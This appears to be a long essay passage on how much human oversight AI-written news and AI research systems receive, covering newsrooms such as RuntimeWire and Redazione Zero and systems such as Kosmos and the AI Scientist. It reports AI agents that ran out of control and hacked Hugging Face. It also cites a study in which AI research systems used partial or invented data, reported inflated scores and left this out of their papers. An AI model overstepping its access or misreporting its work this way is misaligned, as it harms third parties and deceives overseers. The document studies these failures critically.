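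The Conversation gives an example of such a template rule. The software writes "strong earthquake" if the magnitude is above 7 and "minor earthquake" if it is below 4. The rule has no wording for magnitudes from 4 to 7. An editor can find this flaw by reading the rule, as with the council template that could not report a postponement, and one correction fixes every later report.

RADAR's three checks catch different faults. Reading a sample of the finished articles can reveal clumsy wording or a sentence that makes no sense for a particular town. Tracing claims back to the data can reveal, for example, that the template presents a percentage as a number of people. Inspecting the template's logic covers rules that the sampled articles may not have triggered.

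Tracing the data and inspecting the logic come close to checking every article in advance, but they can miss errors that arise when rules interact. A template with 20 independent either-or choices has more than a million possible versions, so an editor can check each choice but not every combination. That is a good reason to read a sample of the articles too, as RADAR does, so its method is partly output review. The local newspapers that receive the articles also decide which ones to print.

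All this assumes that the data are right. The *Guide to Automated Journalism* recommends the method for repetitive topics with clean, accurate and structured data, and earthquakes seem an ideal case. The Los Angeles Times program Quakebot inserts figures from US Geological Survey (USGS) alerts into a pre-written story. In June 2017 it reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara that had in fact happened in 1925. According to iMediaEthics, a journalism ethics site, researchers at the California Institute of Technology had updated the earthquake's entry in the USGS database, which triggered an email alert that gave the year as 2025 instead of 1925. The newspaper deleted an automated tweet and corrected the story.

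The newspaper had chosen a good source, but even a good source can send a false alert. Quakebot had covered hundreds of earthquakes since 2014 without another known error of this size. CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* reports that the alerts carry a warning that no seismologist has reviewed them, and that the false earthquake never appeared on the USGS website. A rule rejecting any alert without the current date would have stopped this one, which was dated eight years in the future. The USGS later added a human confirmation step to its process.

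It isn't clear whether anyone read the story before publication. The Times told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews every Quakebot post, which is hard to reconcile with an automated tweet about a false earthquake. An editor who only compared the story with the alert would have found that they agreed, so the missing check was on the alert itself.

### Accurate sources and false summaries

Generative systems can produce false text from a correct source. *AI-powered journalism* gives two early examples from Monok, a Swedish company whose software condensed existing news articles into new ones. The software changed a seven-year-old into a 70-year-old and a Palestinian student at Harvard into a Greek one. Human editors caught both mistakes before publication.

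Bloomberg, the financial news company, had similar trouble with AI summaries of its own articles. It corrected at least three dozen of them in the first three months of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). That figure includes only the errors that somebody noticed. In one case, the article correctly reported that President Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but the summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. Bloomberg could hardly have chosen a better input than an article by its own journalists. The company replied that 99 per cent of its summaries met its editorial standards and that journalists could remove a summary before or after publication (The Washington Times, 2025).

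Researchers have measured how often such errors occur, but they count different things.

| Measurement | What the system received | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | One news article | Sentences in the summary | The article contradicted 2.5 per cent and could not confirm another 14.7 per cent |
| Vectara | One article, from simple news to technical manuals | Summaries with unsupported content | 3.3 per cent for the best model, over 10 per cent for several well-known ones |
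| Hagar and colleagues | 10 to 300 documents on one subject | Answers with at least one unsupported claim | 30 per cent |
| Yu and colleagues | One news article to rewrite for a given audience | Essential facts missing from the new version | 20 to 29 per cent, depending on the model |

Most of the errors in the browser study were minor. Sentences without support in the article typically contained loose wording or added background that was usually true, and many contradictions were as small as a plural in place of a singular. Xia and colleagues estimate that invented claims made up less than 1 per cent of all sentences. But a summary has about ten sentences, so a 2.5 per cent contradiction rate means about one contradicted sentence in every four summaries. Depending on the browser, only 12 to 42 per cent of summaries had no faults.

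Hagar and colleagues found few invented names or numbers either. More often the tools overinterpreted their sources, for instance by turning a senator's opinion at a hearing into a statement of fact about TikTok's dangers. The council service could similarly turn a councillor's prediction that the library will close into a statement that it will. Vectara's rates are best treated as approximate because they depend on an automated detector, and the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that such detectors struggle with difficult cases.

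People make mistakes in summaries too, but they still seem to summarize better than models do. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Raters who did not know who or what had written each summary judged the human ones more faithful to the source and more informative, but found those by GPT and Claude more coherent. A coherent summary is therefore not necessarily a faithful one. Developers have since released stronger models, so error rates may have fallen.

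In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether better standing instructions could prevent these errors. They had four models rewrite 12 news articles from Germany, Australia and China for five audiences, such as specialists in the subject and young people who get their news on social media. Each model wrote every version twice, once with a basic instruction and once with an explicit order not to change the facts, the attributions or the balance between positions, for a total of 480 texts. A researcher and a journalist had identified 31 essential facts in the original articles, and a program checked which of them each text kept.

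None of the 480 texts left out so much that the main idea changed, but on average they omitted about a quarter of the essential facts. For example, one article described a plan to turn vacant buildings into affordable housing, and a version for young readers didn't mention that safety requirements would stay in force. The explicit order reduced omissions by 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model, but the models still left out 17 to 28 per cent of the essential facts. The texts had to be 120 to 180 words long in English and German, which may explain some of the omissions. But each article had only two to four essential facts, so there was probably room for them.

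The agency behind RADAR, now called PA Media, checks language-model text differently from template articles. It is building a system that uses a language model to summarise stories for radio. The newsletter News Machines quotes PA Media's product development director, Martin Ashplant, as saying that all AI-generated content requires human approval. Unlike RADAR's articles, the radio summaries have no template that an editor could check beforehand.

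## Newsrooms where people choose the stories and machines write them

PA Media requires a person to approve everything its language model writes, but several newer outlets publish without that step. They are among the AI-native newsrooms, which are built around software that finds, writes and checks the news. Jindex.ai, a database of AI projects by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya, lists about 30 such outlets worldwide. Kahn interviewed the people behind five of them, in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy. At some, an editor reads every story, while others leave nearly the whole process to machines.

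*AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises those interviews. An AI system drafted the summary and Abu-Fadel edited it, so it comes from a pipeline with output review. The table below lists the five outlets alongside Daily News, whose software writes town papers from municipal records, and a trial at the Belgian publisher Mediahuis. According to Aspen Digital, agents in that trial handle routine coverage by scanning feeds, drafting stories and checking them for factual and legal problems.

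| Outlet | Who or what selects the stories | Who reads them before publication | Who or what can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuntimeWire (American technology news), one story from a conference | The founder | Unclear | The founder or the software |
| RuntimeWire, ordinary stories | A language model, under the founder's instructions | Nobody, if the software releases them automatically | The software |
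| Redazione Zero (Italian general news) | Agents, under the publisher's charter | Nobody | Automated checkers; the publisher can withdraw a story later |
| Moj Kraj (Croatian local news) | A score that each draft must reach | Unclear | The same score |
| Tucson Daily Brief (Arizona local news) | Feeds supply the routine items | The founder reads the meeting reports but not the routine items | The founder, for the meeting reports |
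| Journal Métro (Montreal local news) | Unclear | The editor-in-chief | The editor-in-chief |
| Daily News (American town papers) | Unclear | 34 titles have a human editor and 11 have none | The editor, where there is one |
| Mediahuis trial (routine news) | Agents | A human editor | The editor |

People who pick each story by hand but read none of the results are hard to find. RuntimeWire's founder may have done this for one story. When outlets publish unread text, software usually picks the individual stories too, and the operator chooses only the sources and rules. At Mediahuis, software finds the story but an editor decides whether it runs. This pattern makes economic sense because someone with time to pick every story usually has time to glance at the result, and an outlet saves the most by doing neither.

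### Six minutes at RuntimeWire

Ryan Merket, an entrepreneur with two decades in technology start-ups, founded RuntimeWire in May 2026. Its best-known story was about an incident in which more than 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents went out of control and communicated with one another, and some hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave details at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. RuntimeWire had nobody there but published the news three hours before Wired magazine.

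Merket told Gizmodo (*An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*, 2026) that he found the material while scrolling through X, where he noticed a photograph that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had posted from the conference. It showed a QR code that led to the live captions of the talk. Merket captured a transcript of the captions, recognised that it contained something new and submitted it to his system. The software compared it with information about the speakers, official materials and existing records of the incident, and then wrote the article. According to Kahn, the first version went online about six minutes after Merket submitted the transcript.

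This is the strongest form of input control. Merket made his choice after the event, with the speakers' words in front of him, while the operator of the council service picks a meeting before anyone has voted and has only an agenda. Merket also found a source that his software might never have looked for, and he decided that the public record was strong enough to support a story. Before the software began writing, he knew roughly what a correct article would have to report.

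It is less clear whether he read the article before it was published. RuntimeWire's ethics page states that "the pipeline starts and ends with people", which suggests that he did. But Merket told Gizmodo that the system "researched, drafted, edited, and fact-checked the story", and he described no human step between submission and publication. The system had to do all of that work within the same six minutes, so he could have read a short article in the time left but could hardly have checked each claim in it.

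The article seems to have been accurate. Gizmodo found it a flat, mechanical play-by-play with little insight, but reported no factual errors. But one success under favourable conditions is weak evidence about the method. The source was a near-verbatim record of what OpenAI's staff had announced, and the person who supplied it understood the subject.

Most RuntimeWire stories start with an automated search instead. *How I Built RuntimeWire* (Merket, 2026) describes a "mostly-autonomous" newsroom in which agents work as assignment editor, reporter and copy desk. Every 30 seconds, a program checks which sources are due for a visit. The sources include news feeds, web pages and lists of accounts on X. If the program finds a post from a longer thread, it collects up to about 50 posts to keep the context. A simple rule assigns each item a likely category, such as funding or new products. Then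 a small, fast language model selects stories from up to 25 candidates at a time, following instructions that Merket wrote and adjusted more than any others. The system discards anything older than about 48 hours. It writes up the approved stories and either publishes them at once or queues them for later.

The founder picked the famous story himself, but a model normally chooses the stories. Merket wrote in May that he had automated himself out of as much of the work as he could, which is hard to reconcile with the ethics page's description of a pipeline that starts and ends with people. Practice may have changed by August, when the site was advertising for a contract writer. Or the people at the start may be Merket writing the instructions, in which case the ethics page is describing an operator who sets rules.

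The software is selective. Ingram, in *A replay of the “are bloggers journalists?” debate but with AI*, reports that RuntimeWire published 2.3 per cent of 71,796 stories, or about 1,650. Ingram describes all 71,796 as written, but Merket's account of the pipeline makes it more likely that most were candidates that the software collected but never wrote up. Either way, the figure measures how much the system rejects, not how many of the 1,650 published stories were accurate or how many Merket read.

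### The charter at Redazione Zero

Redazione Zero's publisher, the software developer Emilio Salmeri, plays no part in any individual story before it appears. Each morning two agents gather the news independently, one using an Anthropic model and the other an OpenAI model. Automated checks filter what they find. The system then selects and writes stories under an editorial charter published on the site, and separate AI verifiers can block an article if they detect a mistake. Finally, an AI editor writes an editorial explaining the day's choices.

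Using two companies' models to gather the news may reduce the chance that both miss the same event, although models trained on similar text can overlook the same things. The daily editorial gives readers reasons for the selection, which few newspapers do. But nobody reads it before release either, and a language model can write a plausible explanation of a choice without access to what produced the choice.

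Salmeri exercises his control through the charter, which rules out crime and court reporting. It allows health coverage, but without medical advice or information about doses, and it forbids articles from making a minor identifiable. Salmeri told Kahn that the rules are strictest where his own responsibility is greatest. They also cover subjects where a single mistake can seriously harm someone, so they make sense for a publisher who will not read the articles.

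Some of the charter's rules apply to inputs and others to finished text. A ban on court reporting can be applied before any writing starts, because the software can drop a story as soon as it detects the subject. The rule about minors requires checking the draft, because an article on a harmless topic, such as a village football club, identifies a child if it mentions the goalkeeper's age and her father's bakery. At Redazione Zero, Salmeri depends on automated checkers to apply the rules about finished text.

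Salmeri takes a direct part only after publication. Readers who challenge an article get a reply within 48 hours, and he decides himself whether to correct or withdraw it. Abu-Fadel reports that he told his interviewer the system "does not rule on its own conduct". The outlet has published four corrections. That would be reassuring if readers checked its articles closely, but worrying if the site had few articles or few readers, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

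One of the four involved a misinterpreted fact-check, possibly a fact-checking article that the system used as a source. Most editors would put fact-checks on a list of safe sources. But a fact-check has to repeat a false claim to refute it, and software that leaves out the refutation will publish the claim as true.

### Which outlet has more oversight

RuntimeWire probably had more human oversight of the conference story. Merket knew the source, so he could have noticed a serious error within a few minutes of reading the published article, and then corrected it. His name was also on the article, which gave him a reason to look. But this assumes he read it soon after it appeared. If he didn't, he had excellent control over the input but knew no more about the output than the operator who picked Tuesday's council meeting.

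For ordinary stories, the two outlets have similar levels of human oversight, and Redazione Zero may have more. Its publisher has a defined task to complete by a deadline after publication, and he learns from complaints what the system got wrong. If he also revises the charter in response, he is doing what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, though a weak version that starts only when a reader notices something and writes in. RuntimeWire also has a correction process, and Merket considers every error his to fix. But it is harder to establish what Merket does between writing the instructions and hearing of a mistake than what Salmeri does, since Salmeri openly describes himself as absent.

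The newsrooms' descriptions of themselves suggest the opposite ranking. RuntimeWire has an editor-in-chief, a byline on every story and an ethics page about people, while Redazione Zero advertises a newsroom without a human in the loop. That contrast fits when the conference story is compared with an ordinary morning at Redazione Zero, but it fits RuntimeWire's own ordinary stories much less well.

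### One story or a rule for all of them

Both founders chose inputs, yet choosing one story and writing a rule for every story give a person quite different kinds of control.

The main difference is what the person knows when making the choice. Merket had the transcript, while Salmeri wrote his charter before any of the events his outlet would cover, so he had to think in categories such as crime, courts and health. A program then assigns each story to a category, which can be an editorial decision. The hacking of Hugging Face, for example, could count as technology news or as crime. An editor who had banned crime reporting would notice the ambiguity and decide. At Redazione Zero the software classifies the story, perhaps differently on different days, and the person who wrote the ban may never learn that the question came up.

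The two also differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Without Merket, there would have been no story from the captions. In the terms used earlier, he was in the loop for the selection, like a gate. Salmeri's rules keep running without him, even if they contain a mistake. A badly worded rule about health can therefore affect every health article until somebody traces the fault, whereas a bad choice of story produces only one bad article.

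Rules have advantages over picking stories by hand. Salmeri's charter is public, so a reader can point to a breach. Salmeri can test it on old stories, and any improvement he makes applies to all later ones. A rule also still applies when an editor's judgment may fail. Merket had a strong incentive to publish before Wired did, and a person hurrying to be first is not well placed to judge whether the evidence is strong enough. RuntimeWire recognises this to some extent, since its system holds back a story if it can't attribute a central fact.

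Selecting stories by hand also takes a lot of time. At RuntimeWire, spending ten seconds on each of 71,796 candidates would take almost 200 hours. The outlet publishes so few of them that reading all of its roughly 1,650 articles, at three minutes each, would take less than half as long, about 83 hours. Properly checking those articles against their sources would take some 550 hours at 20 minutes each. But if a founder has only a few hours a week to give, reading finished articles looks like a better use of them than choosing topics.

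### When an outlet calls its settings oversight

The small outlet gentic.news counts choosing sources as human oversight. Under the heading "Human Oversight" on its *Transparency & Trust* page, it first acknowledges that nobody reviews individual articles before publication. It then lists what a person does maintain: the choice of sources, the quality rules, lists of blocked names, the system's architecture, bug fixes and security.

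A data engineer built the AI news site and runs it alone. Its software scans 42 feeds and six X accounts every six hours. Three rounds of filtering leave 10 to 15 per cent of the items. The software then fetches the full original text, looks for other reports of the same event and adds background from a database of more than 3,200 companies, people and technologies. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek writes the article under more than 50 rules. The inputs are carefully controlled, and the engineer picked each source by hand.

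The finished article gets much less attention. The clearest test the page describes at this stage is that the software rejects articles under 2,000 characters. Articles must also contain attributions, names and structured sections. A false article could meet all of these requirements. Every 90 minutes, an agent runs one of several tasks on the site, which include fact-checking published articles.

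Most of the list is therefore design rather than oversight. The exception is bug fixes, which include data-quality problems and recovery from errors. An engineer who notices that articles keep confusing two companies and fixes the cause is exercising oversight. How often this happens depends on how much of the output the engineer looks at. The page mentions "quality monitoring" by a human but does not describe it. It also contradicts itself about whether a person sees each article, stating in one place that an editor "writes, edits, or reviews individual articles before publication".

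### Local news

The local outlets have fewer people and more places to cover, and they divide the work in several ways.

Moj Kraj follows more than 124 Croatian localities through over 2,000 sources. It produces about 100 drafts a day, and only 20 to 30 score high enough to be published. Abu-Fadel writes that the developer, Tihomir Jauk, scores the drafts on qualities such as neutrality. With that many drafts, it is more likely that his software scores them on criteria he chose. If he does read them all, Moj Kraj reviews its output more than almost any other outlet in the table.

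Moj Kraj selects stories after they are written, as the council service does with its publishing threshold, and the score determines which drafts are rejected. "The council voted to close the library" is a neutral sentence, so it would score well even if the council had voted to postpone. Rejecting three-quarters of the drafts may also leave gaps. With at most 30 stories a day for more than 124 places, most places will have no story of their own on a given day, and residents can't tell whether nothing happened or a draft about their village was rejected.

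At Tucson Daily Brief, Nicholas De Leon decides what to check according to the stakes. He checks his meeting reports but lets routine items go out unread. He considers the report drafts about 90 per cent ready, but the remaining 10 per cent is not marked, so he has to go through the whole draft to find it. The site does not yet make a profit, and his time is presumably one of its scarcer resources. Sorting by stakes is probably the best use of that time, provided that the routine items really are routine.

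Journal Métro has gone further and employs only one person in its newsroom, editor-in-chief Olivier Robichaud. He verifies each draft before publication, so he is fully in the loop, but the outlet can publish only as much as he can check. If the volume grows, he will have to hire someone or check faster, which outsiders would not be able to see.

Daily News shows what a company may do when it expands before it has the staff. The label on its 11 titles without a local editor is honest and useful, because residents know to be careful with a surprising report. But nobody can use the label to stop such a report. The other 34 titles have an editor, but that doesn't establish that someone reads every article. An editor can read everything with one paper and a few articles a day, but may read only the headlines when the queue is long.

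### What a stopwatch can reveal

Outlets seldom publish records of who on staff read each article, so critics have looked at how quickly articles appear. Quartz, a business news site that has published AI-written articles, put out at least 52 articles under one byline in a single day. Even in a ten-hour working day, that leaves under 12 minutes for each. No reporter can research and write news articles at that rate for ten hours, but a person could read each one and compare it with a press release in that time. The figure is therefore strong evidence that the named person did not write the articles in the ordinary sense, but weak evidence about whether anyone read them, especially since other editors may have shared the work.

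The Wire by Acutus, another outlet with machine-written news, reportedly had a human step that took 44 seconds. If correct, this figure is more damaging. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person would read some 175 words in that time, little more than half of a 300-word council summary, and have no time to open the source. A very short time can rule out a careful check, though 44 seconds might be enough to approve a text the person had already read in an earlier window. A long time cannot prove that a check took place, because a person who had stepped away might take 20 minutes.

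By this measure, RuntimeWire's six minutes fall in between. They include the machine's work, so Merket himself spent less time than that, but he had done his most useful reading before the six minutes began.

### A survey of American newspapers

AI-native outlets are few and tend to be open about what they are. Far more machine-written news probably appears in ordinary newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* is the largest attempt to find it. The researchers collected 186,000 articles that about 1,500 newspapers had published online in the summer of 2025 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram classified nearly 17,000 of them as partly or wholly AI-written, which is the 9 per cent figure cited in the first section. The share was higher at smaller, local papers and varied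 between owners.

The researchers then examined 100 of the flagged articles by hand and found that five disclosed the use of AI. If the 100 were a fair sample, the true disclosure rate is probably between 2 and 11 per cent. So readers of these papers know much less than readers of Redazione Zero, who can at least look up the rules.

The audit covers only published text, not who selected, read or changed it. If a reporter attends a council meeting, has a model draft the article from her notes and spends an hour correcting it, the detector may still flag the result, just as it would flag an article that a model wrote from a transcript and no one edited. The 9 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the share of articles published without anyone reading them, and the true share could be far lower.

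Another result from the same study supports this caution. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, AI text was several times as common in opinion pieces as in news articles. Many of the flagged pieces came from prominent guests, and editors at these papers surely reviewed them even though AI had written at least some of the text.

The detector makes mistakes too. If it wrongly flagged one in every 100 human-written articles, those errors would account for about 1,700 of the 17,000. That would not change the overall finding, but it would matter to a reporter whose article was wrongly flagged.

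To separate reviewed articles from unreviewed ones, researchers would need a newsroom's internal records of who opened each draft, for how long, and what they changed. They could then compare the same software's error rates with and without a person reading the drafts. RuntimeWire publishes some operating statistics, which is more than most newspapers do, but a count of rejected stories isn't enough to make this comparison.

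### McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent

The same lack of records makes it hard to judge a dispute over errors at McClatchy, an American newspaper chain. Its Content Scaling Agent produces new versions of articles that the company's journalists have written. As with Bloomberg's summaries, the input is finished journalism, so an error that appears only in a new version must have entered during the rewriting.

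Arguments about such a tool easily go wrong because people count different things. Suppose it produces 100 versions, ten of them with errors, and editors catch nine of the ten before release. A critic can put the error rate at 10 per cent, counting the software's errors, while a manager can put it at 1 per cent, counting only the errors that get past the editors. The manager's figure is the one that matters to readers, but it would rise to 10 per cent if the company took it as a reason to stop checking.

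The reporter chose the subject, interviewed the sources and reviewed every sentence of her article, which gave her more control over an input than any operator in the table has. But she can't know what readers are told about her sources unless someone shows her the new version.

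## Research where people choose the question and machines do the work

Unlike the McClatchy reporter, a scientist who uses an automated research system normally gets to see the finished text. The scientist supplies a question and often a dataset. The system, which developers call an AI scientist, then searches the literature, writes and runs code, interprets the results and returns a report or a complete paper. The work behind the report can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and the scientist may never look at it.

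### From a question to a report in Kosmos

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI scientist of the same name, from Edison Scientific, that searches existing data for discoveries. One run used data from a research group that had found that activating certain neurons lets a mouse's body cool, and that cooled mice then suffer smaller brain injuries. The group had also measured the chemicals in the brains of cooled mice, of mice with the same neurons active but kept warm, and of untreated mice. Kosmos received these measurements and was asked which metabolic changes might explain why cooling protects the brain. Scientists could not add anything until the run ended, because the system doesn't let them step in between its cycles.

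In each cycle, Kosmos starts up to ten tasks. Some agents analyse the data, and others find and read papers. The system summarises their findings in a shared record, which it uses to propose the next cycle's tasks. In a run of up to 12 hours, it performs an average of 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, running 42,000 lines of code and reading 1,500 papers. At the end, it writes three or four reports, in which every statement cites either a paper or the code file that produced the result.

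In the mouse run, the software compared the groups and found that cooling had affected nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, more than anything else. The raw materials had decreased and the products had increased, as happens when cells recycle old nucleotides. The software then tested whether the cells were instead making new nucleotides from scratch, and ruled that out because it found no strong correlation with the ingredients for that process.

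The group that collected the data had already reached the same main conclusion as Kosmos in work it had not yet published, and the sizes of the main changes matched almost exactly. But Kosmos had no good reason to rule out the rival explanation. The measurements were taken at a single point in time, and only measurements over time can establish how fast cells make something. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge this. Although the scientists had asked a sensible question and supplied good data, one of Kosmos's conclusions went further than the data allowed.

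To find out how often Kosmos is wrong, the developers gave expert scientists 102 statements from three of its reports, without the code or papers behind them. The experts marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. They supported 79.4 per cent of the statements overall. The rate was 85.5 per cent for statements from data analysis and 82.1 per cent for statements from the literature, but only 57.9 per cent for statements that interpreted or combined findings. There were only 19 statements in that last group, and the experts supported 11, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a little over a third to about three-quarters. Even so, the group with the least support was probably the one a reader would most want to use, since its statements explain what the results mean. Mitchener and colleagues suspect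 that the software tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important.

Each discovery in a report rests on about 25 claims. At the average error rate, about five of those claims would be wrong, for a total of 15 to 20 in a whole run, and the report doesn't mark which ones.

How the data is prepared and how the question is worded both affect what Kosmos investigates. Collaborators got the best results from clearly labelled, properly normalised data, and in three of the seven published cases, preliminary runs had gone in other directions when the scientists prepared the data differently. Careful inputs can improve the odds of a good report, but two runs with identical inputs may arrive at different discoveries, so a scientist cannot tell from the inputs whether a given report is good.

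Checking everything in a run would be impractical, since it represents about 700 hours of work if, as Mitchener and colleagues assume, an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to complete a data analysis. But a single discovery draws on only eight or nine agent runs, so by the same assumption a scientist who wanted to rely on it could redo the analyses behind it in two or three working days. Mitchener and colleagues call human evaluation after the run crucial, and they know of no automated method that can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

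### What people chose for the AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, developed by the company Sakana AI with university researchers, also comes up with the research idea. It then runs machine-learning experiments and writes a paper about them. In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on negative and unexpected results at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop's organisers had agreed to this, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system but not which ones.

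*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes the papers as entirely AI-generated and also records the decisions people made during the process.

| Stage | What people decided | What they could see |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | To give the system the workshop's theme | The workshop's website |
| Instructions | To ask for more applied ideas, in fields such as finance and public health | About 20 ideas from the first attempt |
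| Ideas | To pursue three, two from the first batch and one from the second | About 40 ideas |
| Finished papers | To submit one paper for each idea | Several complete papers for each idea, from repeated runs |

Nobody edited the ideas, code, results or text. The first three decisions are input control. The fourth is output review, because people examined finished papers and held most of them back. Yamada and colleagues compare this review to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit, but they class it as managing the process rather than as having a human in the loop. Their classification is fair with respect to authorship, since the software wrote every word, but less convincing with respect to control, because rejecting a bad paper protects its readers as well as rewriting it does.

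This kind of selection can make a system look much more reliable than it is. Suppose only one run in ten produces a paper worth submitting. Fifteen runs would have a 79 per cent chance of producing at least one, and a person who recognised it could submit that paper and discard the rest. Without that person, the workshop would receive 15 papers, most of them poor. Yamada and colleagues say openly that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, not how often it would.

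One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The paper described a method meant to help neural networks combine familiar elements in new ways, and reported that it did not help. The workshop's reviewers liked the honest negative result, but asked for a clearer reason why the method should have worked and for tests on other kinds of networks and tasks.

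When Yamada and colleagues reviewed the code themselves, they found a more basic problem. About 57 per cent of the data overlapped between the training set and the test set. Machine-learning researchers keep the two separate because a model can do well on examples it has already seen without having learned anything general. The overlap could therefore have made the results unreliable, and none of the concerns they report from the workshop's reviewers mention it. The team also found faults that a careful reader could have spotted in the paper itself, such as a figure that contradicted the text.

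*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later account published in Nature, reports that people manually filtered for the most promising outputs at every stage. It gives three criteria for the final choice: the idea had to fit the workshop, the code had to implement it correctly and run without errors, and the formatting had to be right. If people applied the second criterion carefully, they looked at the code before submission, which is more review than most of the newsrooms in the previous section carry out. They could still have missed the overlap, because code can implement an idea correctly and test it on the wrong data.

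Lu and colleagues argue that the same papers would have existed without the filtering, along with others, at a greater total cost. But reviewers would have had to read those extra papers. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that the workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent for the main conference, and they judged none of their three papers good enough for the main conference. Those papers date from early 2025, however, and the team found that newer language models wrote better ones.

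They measured that improvement with an automated checker, which reads a paper and recommends acceptance or rejection. On papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data, the checker matched the conference's decisions about as well as human reviewers had matched each other in an earlier experiment. However, it accepted 52 per cent of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 per cent for the human reviewers. The human reviewers rejected good papers more often than the checker did. A research group that relied on this checker alone to decide what to publish would therefore publish about half of the papers that a conference would have rejected.

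### Faults that the finished paper conceals

A person who reads only the paper depends on the system to report what it did. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two such systems report what they did: the version of the AI Scientist that wrote the workshop papers, and Agent Laboratory, which can also work without human help. To make sure that the task was not in either system's training data, they invented one in which a program has to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

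In one experiment, Luo and colleagues deliberately gave 20 or 30 per cent of the test examples the wrong label, so even a program that had worked out the rule perfectly should have scored no more than about 80 or 70 per cent. In four of 20 runs, the AI Scientist reported between 97 and 100 per cent. It had used only part of the data provided or made up its own dataset, and the finished papers sometimes left this out. It had not trained on the test data. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose it in either paper. Luo and colleagues could tell that something was wrong because they knew the highest plausible score, but an ordinary reader would have seen an impressive result.

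Another experiment tested how the systems choose which of their own attempts to pursue. The researchers took sets of five attempts, ranked from best to worst, and swapped the test scores so that the attempt with the worst training results appeared to have the best test result. After the swap, the AI Scientist selected the worst attempt 49 per cent of the time, up from zero, and Agent Laboratory selected it 10 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent. A system that makes many attempts and keeps whatever scores well on the test will sometimes keep a lucky result and present it in the paper as a finding. A person who picks the best-looking paper from several runs takes a similar risk, unless they also look at the runs they rejected.

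Luo and colleagues then tested how well an auditor could detect such faults. For each of four faults, they collected 200 research projects, half of which had the fault. The auditor first received only the paper, and then the paper with the code and the logs, which record each step of the work.

| Fault | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable test datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
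| Letting test data into the training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Choosing a misleading measure of success | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the attempts that did well on the test | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Half of the projects were faulty, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. An auditor given only the paper did barely better.

The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these figures don't show how well a human expert would do. The researchers also had to insert some of the faults by hand, because the two systems rarely or never committed them on their own, and a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. But even an expert can't find information that a paper leaves out, so a person could have discovered that the AI Scientist had made up its own data only by looking at the code or logs, or by repeating the experiment.

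Giving the auditor logs and code doesn't solve the problem either. With them, it caught 78 per cent of the faulty projects but also flagged 30 per cent of the sound ones. If one project in ten were faulty, fewer than a quarter of the projects it flagged would be faulty, and somebody would have to investigate every flagged project.

This partly supports Mitchell and colleagues' argument that reviewing output alone is not enough. Anyone can compare a council summary with the transcript, but a research paper describes work that the reader did not see. Reviewing research output therefore has to include the code, the data and the record of abandoned attempts. Someone who reads only the finished paper is better placed to find faults than someone who only chose the question, but for some faults perhaps not much better.

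### Whether people choose better questions

Input control would still be valuable if people were much better than machines at deciding what to study. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this for AI safety research. They had a language model write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field then scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four scorers, who discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

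The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with that preference 77 per cent of the time. The best language model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and most of the others did about as well as chance. Two of these, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so a model can apparently be good at carrying out tasks without being good at this kind of judgment.

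With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The human figure is also an estimate. Often no second researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

Some of the models' failures look fixable. Their preferences shifted by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. They also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals addressed the same question. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the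 models could not search the web. The ten-minute estimate fits the schedule that Baig and colleagues report, six minutes alone and four in discussion.

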